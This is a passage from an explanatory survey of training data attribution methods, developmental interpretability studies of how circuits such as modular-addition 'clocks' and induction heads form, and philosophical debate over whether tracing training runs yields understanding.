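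"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn mainly by looking for wrong labels rather than by retraining without individual examples. The researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The same portion of a ranking by influence functions contained fewer than half, but the researchers had applied influence functions only to the network's last layer to save computation. The result makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but a score can help find a wrong label without correctly predicting the effect of removing the image.

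### Differentiating the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, again trace influence through the whole training run. They give every training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, and treat the run as one function from these weights to the final output. They calculate its exact derivative with respect to each weight. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, they add up the derivatives for those examples and reverse the sign.

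For plain stochastic gradient descent, MAGIC computes the same derivative as Hara's backward pass, but it also handles other training rules such as Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients. Researchers can replay the training between checkpoints, so the number of states they must store grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random sets of training examples, retraining without each set, and calculating the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test example. They averaged this correlation over many test examples. For ResNet-9, a small image network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the average was 0.96, while the existing methods they compared it with reached at most about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the average was 0.97, while the other methods did no better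 than guessing. The Gemma-2B test covered only fine-tuning, a short further stage of training, and changed only a small set of added weights.

"Exact" refers only to the derivative. As in the example with weights 1 and −1, an exact derivative may be of little use for predicting the effect of a larger change. The predictions become less accurate as researchers remove more data, and the method works only if small changes to the weights of the examples have smooth effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. One remedy is to begin the analysis after a few hundred updates, but the scores then exclude any influence from the earliest part of training.

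The main practical limit is computation. Each test question takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 1,000 questions would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share computation among questions. One backward pass can score a weighted sum of many test losses, so they chose a few informative sums and used their scores to estimate the individual ones.

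Chen and colleagues first measured the full method on 500 test questions, retraining 300 times for each removal fraction. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.91 for ResNet-9 and 0.995 for a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. With 5% removed, it fell to 0.78 for ResNet-9 but was 0.996 for the language model. With only 50 backward passes for the 500 questions and 1% of the data removed, the best version of the method reached 0.34 for ResNet-9 and 0.39 for the language model. These correlations were higher than those of the alternatives they tried with the same compute, but less than half those of the full method, which used ten times as many passes.

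| Method | What researchers need | Main approximation | Does the order of the data count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | The final weights and the data | Training has reached a minimum | No |
| Backward pass through SGD (Hara and colleagues) | Batches, step sizes and weights at every step | The effect of removal is a straight line | Yes |
| TracIn at checkpoints (Garima and colleagues) | A few checkpoints and the data | Later updates don't change an example's effect | Not between checkpoints |
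| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | A run that they can replay exactly | The effect of removal is a straight line | Yes |

### Influence changes from run to run

Before Søgaard proposed a test for training-opacity based on the order of the data, he had used data order to criticise attribution. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They scored the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images. Then they retrained the networks with different starting weights, data order or batch size, and scored the influence again. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores from two runs that differed in this way.

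| Method | Different starting weights | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each example and retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| TracIn at every update | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first row matters most because researchers actually removed examples and retrained the model instead of approximating the retraining. Even so, an example's influence in one run predicted almost nothing about its influence in another. K and Søgaard conclude that a training example's influence on a test example also depends on the state of the model and on the other examples. They therefore reject actual removal as a gold standard and recommend averaging scores over many possible states of the model.

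K and Søgaard describe all the methods as extremely sensitive, which seems too strong for TracIn at checkpoints. But stable scores need not be accurate. A score that ignores the order of the data will change little when the order changes, even if the true influence changes a lot. They also note that the most stable methods did worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted.

Some uses also don't need a full ranking of training examples for every test example. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) examines self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, in two text models. When researchers changed the starting weights, data order and batch size together, these scores were considerably more stable than the influence-function scores in K and Søgaard's experiments. A mislabeled example is likely to look unusual in any run, so it makes sense that people can find it without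 knowing the exact course of training.

#### Fixing the run

Ilyas and Engstrom ask how the training examples influenced one particular model. They keep the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice the same, and change only the training examples. The question then has a definite answer, because any difference between the original model and the retrained one comes from the change to the data. In the one-weight network, the influence of target 1 is −0.25 in a run that used it first and −0.5 in a run that used it last, and both values are correct because they describe different models.

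This approach requires a training record detailed enough for exact replay. Older methods may do badly in these tests and still be useful, since many of them estimate what would happen on average in new runs. Someone who wants the average can run MAGIC with several seeds and combine the results, though that multiplies the computation required.

#### Describing a distribution over runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead include the randomness in what they measure. A dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and they ask how removing an example changes that distribution. If the two orders in the one-weight network are equally likely, the final weight is 0.25 or 0.5, with an average of 0.375. Without target 1, it is always 0. Removing the target therefore lowers the average by 0.375 and eliminates the variation between runs.

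Looking only at the average prediction can miss important effects of removing a data point. In one small regression task, removing a certain point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average.

On this view, K and Søgaard's low correlations reflect noisy measurements rather than a failure of influence functions. One image out of 1,000 barely changes the distribution, so researchers would need many runs to separate its effect from chance. This is a good defence of the methods as estimates of an average, but it doesn't justify computing scores from a single run and treating them as facts about the data in general.

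The best way to measure a training example's influence depends on the purpose. An engineer investigating an error in a model already in use needs to know the example's influence in the run that produced that model. An engineer deciding which examples to leave out before training a new model needs the distribution of influence across possible runs, because nobody knows in advance which path the new run will take.

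### Large language models

Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a search for the training texts that most influenced a model to complete a sentence about the first US president with "George Washington". In the top texts, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. The researchers studied this pattern further by writing artificial sequences and calculating their influence.

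Such findings can suggest what kind of text a model learns from, but they weren't checked by retraining the model, which would take an enormous amount of computation at this size. That work used an approximation called EK-FAC, one of the methods that did no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's Gemma test. Gemma's fine-tuning may be an unusually hard case for EK-FAC because the test concerned one specific run, but the result is still a reason to treat individual scores with caution.

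*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources of error in methods that follow the training path. The largest correctable source was a mismatch between the attribution formula and the training rule. Many methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to past gradients. An example therefore affects the size of later steps as well as the direction of the step it is used in.

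The researchers derived a version for AdamW and tested it by removing an example from a single update and continuing the run. They then measured the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual change in loss.

| Model and training | Step size | Assuming SGD | Using AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
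| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Larger steps and longer paths both made the estimates worse. This fits the derivation, because a straight-line approximation is less accurate for a large step and its errors accumulate over later updates. The correlations are lower than MAGIC's, but Deng and colleagues removed one example from one update and approximated the curvature, so the two sets of results don't measure the same thing.

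The length of the path matters even more when researchers try to trace training from the beginning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They applied MAGIC to all 30,518 updates of a run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step during the backward pass. Even 0.4% growth over that many steps multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and the common 32-bit format overflows near 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite.

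Limiting the size of the derivative removed the overflow, but the scores then had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining in two runs. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained models, so neither is clearly different from zero. Limiting the derivative also makes it inexact, so the experiment can't show how much of the error comes from this change and how much from the failure of straight-line prediction over a long run.

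The results were much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the larger model, trained it for 100 more updates on new data, and scored only that data. In four such stretches from different parts of training, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. A dot product of gradients at one checkpoint, the basic ingredient of TracIn, gave a correlation close to zero on the same kind of test. In the smaller model, the correlation was at least 0.90 in some short stretches but fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 updates, although they also changed the batch size.

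The scores also varied between runs, as K and Søgaard had warned. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or training rules, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more consistent. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their usual share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Someone could therefore expect these types to contain the most influential blocks in a new run, but could not predict which blocks those would be.

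Other recent work mostly speeds up the calculation or changes it. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents software that is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest existing libraries. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished model and a text it has generated. The method adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely, and then less likely, and measures how the loss on each training text changes. It doesn't require a record of the training run, but it can't show when during training an example mattered.

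Even an accurate score for each example may miss what examples do together. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a controlled test of influence functions on behaviours that plausibly depend on specific training examples, and found that interactions between examples still played a considerable role. Lee's team found one such case when they removed whole types of data for eight epochs. Without the worked examples, their model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Yet the average score of the worked examples had been close to zero, because helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

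## Following features and abilities across checkpoints

Attribution scores can link a model's skill at arithmetic to certain worked examples, but they don't show what internal structure the model learned from them. Researchers can look for the structure behind an ability in checkpoints saved during training, and see when it forms and what it does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers call this developmental interpretability.

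### A network that adds on a circle

The best-understood case is a small network from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

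The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights that it adds by rotation, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 14 does leave a remainder of 2. The network carries out these steps:

1. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
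2. It combines the values for a and b using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, while the right answer's is 2. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

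A weighted sum of those five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The description therefore covers nearly everything the finished network does.

### Why the circuit forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then calculated two measures at checkpoints across training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the outputs, to measure how well the circular method would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and used the training pairs, to measure how well the network does without the method.

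| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the second phase, the loss on the training pairs stays low while the excluded loss rises. The network therefore increasingly relies on the circular method, even for pairs it had already memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the network's answers to new pairs don't improve yet because the memorized solution still adds noise to them.

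Suppose the circuit puts the right answer to a new pair 2 points ahead, but leftover memorization adds 5 points to a wrong answer, so the network gets the pair wrong. Once memorization adds less than 2 points, the network gets the pair right, even if the circuit hasn't changed. If this happens for many pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the circuit and the memorization both change gradually.

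Weight decay seems to drive the change, since the circuit does the same job as memorization with smaller weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or any substitute for it, the jump didn't happen and the excluded loss didn't rise. The amount of data mattered too. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs did well on new pairs almost immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% still didn't do well after 40,000 epochs. These tests support the account with evidence from more than one run.

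This is still an account in hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and could not predict when the jump would come. A measure of this kind also fails if researchers look for the wrong structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn to multiply with remainders seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies because they had been analysed with the mathematics of addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, on division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the weights of these networks also showed a few clear frequencies.

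### One set of features for many checkpoints

Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way, so researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to extract features. When they fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, they can't easily tell whether a feature is new or the autoencoder divided up the model's activity differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose fitted autoencoders with 131,000 features to the same model and data from different random starts, and only 30% of the features matched. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% matched for a set of 512 features but only 54.5% for a set of 32,768.

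A crosscoder avoids having to match features between checkpoints by fitting one set of features to all the checkpoints together. Each feature has a single strength for a given word in a text, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate direction in each checkpoint's activity. If the direction's length is close to zero at a checkpoint, the feature is practically absent there.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and at about the same point the features' directions turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. Before then, the models had mainly learned how common each word is and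 which words tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues liken these two stages to the fitting and compression phases on the information plane, though they didn't measure mutual information.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to form later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity.

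To check that the length of a direction tracks a feature, Ge and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect something from a model's activity. The longer the direction at a checkpoint, the fewer errors the probes made in detecting the feature there, with an average correlation of −0.87. They also switched features off in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen features disrupted the smaller model's choice between "is" and "are", and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk".

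In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They chose four checkpoints from each model and compared two or three at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much it helped the model prefer the right verb form at each checkpoint, then expressed the estimates as shares of their total. In Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features for single languages were replaced by shared ones, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

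Pythia's accuracy on these verbs rose from near 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same, so the accuracy curve alone would not have shown the later changes. But the shares were estimated from gradients, not measured by switching each feature off. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that naming the features is partly subjective, and they couldn't interpret some of the early ones.

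### When does a model acquire an ability?

The point in training when an ability seems to appear can depend on how researchers measure it. A language model's final stage, the readout, turns its internal activity into a score for each possible next token, and the readout is still being trained too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model distinguished singular from plural subjects. At training step 512, a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly from the model's activity, but the model chose the correct verb no more often than chance. Researchers who looked only at the model's answers would date the ability too late.

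The probe doesn't settle the date either, because it shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it. He and colleagues therefore trained four models with 31 million parameters and varied how fast the readout learned. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal speed, step 64 at normal speed, and step 32 at four times normal speed. The faster readout also let the models express available information sooner, while the final losses were almost equal. Each setting had only one run, but the result is good evidence that the timing of an early change in the outputs can depend on the readout.

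Their results for larger models were mixed. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the turning point Ge and colleagues found. OLMo-2 seemed to have a similar period, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Some of the patterns also depended on which checkpoints they analyzed. When He and colleagues fitted shared features to one Pythia readout from the start of training, 24% of the features peaked early and decayed, compared with only 0.02% when they started from step 256.

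This is a reason to be cautious about early features in general. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores for features can't separate trained networks from random ones, so a feature that looks meaningful at an early checkpoint may not be something the model has learned. It is also unclear whether the turning point near step 1,000 is a general stage of learning or specific to Pythia's training.

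### Do other runs form the same structures?

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different random seeds. All of them added on a circle, but they used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies were mostly different. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, then formed their circuits at different times. Every update used the whole training set, so the order of the examples can't explain these differences.

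Changing a network's design can change the method it learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that average the two positions on the circle, whereas the first method in effect multiplies them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps of the averaging method. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, or 2 o'clock again. If the inputs are 3 and 9, the halfway point is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Networks switched sharply from one method to the other as the researchers varied their width and the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input.

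*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric solution even in a network that works with images of numbers. So whether two runs "learned the same thing" depends on the level of description. Both may add by rotation but use different frequencies, and their weights will almost certainly differ.

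Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from a toy model and a small Pythia model, that the features of models trained from two different seeds match only after researchers rotate one model's activity to line up with the other's. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure across four seeds. Within a single run, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds that the overall algorithm for a task often stays the same while the parts that carry it out change, sometimes late in training. The study followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens.

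But even models' predictions can differ from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, in larger models only, slowly converged again. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease should not be treated as an explanation of the disease unless it also appears in models trained from other starting weights.

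### Changing when a structure forms

If researchers understand why a structure forms, they should be able to speed up or delay its formation. The best-studied example is the induction head. An attention head is a unit that draws information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses that information to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

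Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for how many tokens a model reads before these heads appear:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each training text. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, N is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch raises the number of tokens by about 55% but lowers the number of updates by about 23%. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The formula also held for six of the configurations retrained with two more seeds.

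Aoyama and colleagues got the exponents by regression, so the formula doesn't explain why the heads form. Their experiments with the data come closer to explaining this. When they reduced the share of texts in which pairs of tokens recur, the heads became weaker but didn't form significantly later, and at the lowest share they didn't form at all. This makes sense, because a head that continues repetitions can only reduce the loss if the text contains repetitions.

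In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combined this kind of study with influence functions. They estimated how much each training text contributed to an induction head, rather than to the loss on a test example. They then retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, keeping the original seeds and data order and changing at most 10% of the texts during the period when the heads formed. Leaving out the most influential texts delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen texts had almost no effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML or LaTeX code.

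The timing of the intervention can also matter. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), giving more weight to repeated patterns during selected stretches of training made the heads appear as early as step 5,000, instead of at about step 7,000.

In the retrained Pythia models, however, the heads ended up about equally strong whichever texts Chen and colleagues had removed or repeated. The heads began to form even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. The selected texts therefore help explain when the heads formed in a particular run, but the heads formed at all because repetition is common throughout the data. A ranking of individual texts could easily mislead readers here, since none of the top texts was necessary.

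### How much of the behaviour do these histories cover?

For modular addition, one circuit accounts for almost everything the network does, but the studies of language models cover far less of what those models do. Ge and colleagues tested their features on tasks they describe as relatively simple: subject-verb agreement, repeated sequences and sentences in which the model has to pick the right name. Their main results come from one middle layer of each model. Late in training, their checkpoints are almost 14,000 steps apart, so they would miss a structure that formed and disappeared in between.

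Researchers also tend to study structures they already know how to recognize. They can tell when an induction head forms during training because they know what it does and have a test for it. If nobody has worked out the mechanism behind an ability, researchers can still track its accuracy across checkpoints, but they don't yet know which internal change to look for.

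## Whether tracing gives understanding or only documentation

Researchers who trace a training run learn facts such as the order of the data or the step at which a circuit formed. Under Humphreys's definition, this makes the run less opaque to them, because they know more of its relevant elements. But a process is intelligible only if someone can work out roughly how it behaves, and how changes would affect it, without running it step by step. A detailed record of training may not make this possible, just as a shopkeeper with a receipt for every sale may not know why sales fell in March or what a price cut would do.

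### The argument that tracing only documents

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The learning algorithm was never hidden, since anyone with the code can read the rule for every update.
2. A trace adds only the steps that followed from the rule, or numbers calculated from those steps.
3. Carrying out or reading through steps is different from understanding them.
4. A trace therefore documents training without making it more intelligible.

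Boge and Grünke accept the third premise, even though they think tracing helps. They concede that even their Laplacean demon need not gain insight by computing every update. If the demon doesn't automatically understand training when it has all the steps, a person who has only some of them doesn't either.

Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), a chapter for Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), makes a similar point about people. In principle, one could answer why a model gave a certain output by citing the model's entire history, including the training process, the data and where the data came from. Räz argues that this would not be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. Even with the irrelevant facts left out, there may still be too many to grasp.

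Schliesser (2026) describes opacity in *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide or take responsibility. Suppose a hospital has a week to decide whether to withdraw a faulty model that took a month to train. Even with a complete record and the original hardware, a full replay would finish three weeks too late.

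These points show that a trace isn't sufficient for understanding, but they don't support the sceptic's conclusion that it adds none, because someone might use a trace as evidence to work out a better description. Boge and Grünke compare the demon to someone studying a differential equation, who usually finds it far easier to see what the equation means with a solution in hand. The first premise is also incomplete. The code contains the rule for each update, but a run's starting weights and the order of its data may be impossible to find out from the code.

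A narrower question can also turn a record into an explanation. Räz discusses contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened and not another. Nobody could take in a full answer to "Why does the network have these weights?", but the answer to "Why did the one-weight network end at 0.25 and not at 0.5?" is just that target 1 came before target 0. Räz warns that a contrast can leave out what most needs explaining. The answer above takes the step size of 0.5 for granted. With a step size of 0.01, the two orders would have given 0.0099 and 0.01, so the order would hardly have mattered.

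### How much is there to summarize?

Søgaard thinks that making training transparent is difficult. He compares asking how a network reached its weights to asking how someone became the person they are, which would take a complete recording of their life to answer. For a network with n parameters and m batches of data, he estimates that a summary of the training history has to cover at least m × n² interactions, which he explains as the number of parameter updates.

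The number of updates is smaller than Søgaard's formula gives. Each batch changes each parameter at most once, so there are at most m × n changes. A network with two parameters that trains on 1,000 batches makes at most 2,000 changes, while the formula gives 4,000. With a million parameters and a million batches, the maximum is 10¹², while the formula gives 10¹⁸.

The larger number, m × n², is roughly the size of a complete list of how the parameters affected one another. A change in one parameter can alter the gradient of every other parameter at the next update, so listing these effects takes an n × n table for each of the m batches. This table is the curvature matrix H, which attribution methods use to follow a small difference through training.

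Neither number is a minimum for a summary, though. A record for exact replay can leave out the updates, and a summary can be shorter still if the process is regular. For the one-weight network, "each target counts half as much as the next one" describes a run of any length.

Søgaard suggests predicting the final weights from a small number d of dataset characteristics, which he says reduces the problem to d × n numbers for a model with n parameters. With 50 characteristics and a million parameters, that is 50 million numbers, and he concedes that this may still be too many. The prediction also can't be exact when the result depends on the order of the data. In his two-parameter case, the same two examples gave a bias of 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. A prediction from the dataset alone is the same for both orders, so the best compromise is 0.375, which is off by 0.125 in each case.

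He also mentions the more modest option of predicting properties of the finished model, such as its accuracy, from properties of the data. This may lose much of the information, but people often want to know only how well a model will perform.

### Insight without running the process

In 2006 Lenhard distinguished two views of understanding. On the insight view, which Boge and Grünke trace to Richard Feynman's physics lectures, someone understands an equation if they can tell what its solutions are like without solving it. On the pragmatic view, someone understands an equation if they can use it to control phenomena. Boge and Grünke think making a program more transparent requires insight, because people can use a program successfully without knowing how it works.

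Some training processes allow this kind of insight. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both starting at 1, and its loss is

½(h₁u² + h₂v²)

where h₁ and h₂ are positive numbers that measure how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The loss is lowest when both weights are zero. If every update uses the whole training set, gradient descent gives

u′ = (1 − εh₁)u and v′ = (1 − εh₂)v

so each update multiplies each weight by a fixed factor. With a step size ε of 0.5, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.01, the factors are 0.5 and 0.995. After 10 updates, u is about 0.001 but v is still about 0.95, and v takes nearly 1,400 updates to get as low as u.

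A log of those 1,400 updates would contain 2,800 numbers. Someone who understands the factors can replace it with the statement that the network learns quickly in the directions where the loss is steeply curved and slowly in the others. They can also predict what would happen in untried runs. Raising the step size to 2.5 would speed up v but make the first factor −1.5, so u would oscillate and grow without limit.

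The loss of a large network is harder to analyze, because its curvature changes as the weights change. Researchers can sometimes prove results about simplified networks instead. Räz describes work on why stochastic gradient descent usually reaches a low loss instead of getting stuck at a poor set of weights. For some kinds of data, mathematicians have shown that training doesn't get stuck in networks with one hidden layer and purely linear units. Räz calls this a "how-possibly" explanation. It shows one way training could succeed, but it remains open whether the same reason applies to real deep networks. Traces of real training runs could help answer that question, so they could be useful even to people who look for understanding mainly in theory.

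### Understanding a network through its recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording note that a program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network's knowledge of those objects is spread over millions of weights. They conclude that people can understand such a network much more easily through the code that produces it than through the resulting connections.

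Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as a condition of understanding, since a description has to be short enough for a person to use. What a network learns from its data is hard to compress that much, but the recipe for producing the network is compact. It consists of an objective (the loss), an architecture and a learning rule, and people can change one of the three and have some idea what to expect. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains, whose rules of development and learning may be far simpler than the brains that result. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019) names the same three components and points out that designers specify these without working out the computations the network will perform.

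This proposal supports the claim that people can understand training, but not the claim that tracing helps them do so, because the recipe exists before the first update. The sceptic can also object that a short rule may have consequences nobody can foresee. Someone who had only read the recipe for the small network that learned addition with remainders probably would not have guessed that it would add by rotation, or that its accuracy on new pairs would jump so late.

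Nanda and colleagues needed the network's weights and checkpoints to find this out, because the short training recipe was uninformative on its own. The recipe did help them explain what they found, which would have been hard to explain without knowing that training included weight decay.

A recipe also can't explain why two runs that use it turn out differently. Five networks trained with the same recipe all added by rotation but used mostly different frequencies. To explain why one of them used frequency 14, someone would have to look at what was unique to that run, beginning with its random starting weights.

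### Short summaries and faithful ones

Søgaard's main reply to hopes of this kind is that there is a trade-off between short summaries and faithful ones. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave a lot out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Research on automatic text summaries has found that the more they abstract from the original wording, the more sentences they contain that the original doesn't support. Søgaard expects the same of summaries of networks, and he thinks a similar trade-off applies to training, on a larger scale. In symbols, a good summary minimizes

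D + λL

where D is how far the summary departs from the original, L is its length, and λ sets how much each unit of length counts against it.

Suppose, for example, that the one-weight network's targets and starting weight all lie between 0 and 1. A person remembers only the last few targets and guesses that the combined effect of everything earlier is in the middle of its possible range.

| Targets remembered | Largest possible error in the final weight |
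|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | about 0.016 |
| 10 | about 0.0005 |

If L is the number of targets remembered and D is the largest possible error, the best number to remember is five when λ is 0.01 and two when λ is 0.1. The trade-off is mild because each further target halves the error. Remembering ten targets out of a million gives a summary that is both very short and very accurate.

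When the loss has two equally good weights, 1 and −1, training also has a short, accurate summary: a weight that starts close to zero ends near whichever of the two shares its sign. But using this summary requires knowing the starting weight's sign, which a rounding error can change. The trade-off therefore depends on which details matter as well as on how many there are. Søgaard's argument gives a good reason to check every summary for accuracy, but it doesn't show that summaries of training have to be poor.

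Räz describes the same tension more generally. An explanation has to be something people can grasp and has to rest on facts, but making it easier to grasp tends to make it less accurate. Räz notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects approximate explanations of black-box models for this reason and recommends models that people can read as a whole, such as short lists of rules. Räz agrees where such models predict as well as black-box ones, which recent results suggest they can for data in tables. But this advice about which model to build doesn't help someone who wants to understand how an existing network came about.

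*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable to approximations. It compares them to the reasons experts give afterwards for a reliable judgement, which may not describe how they reached it. On this account, an approximate description can give scientists justified insight into a model, provided that empirical tests limit how far they rely on it.

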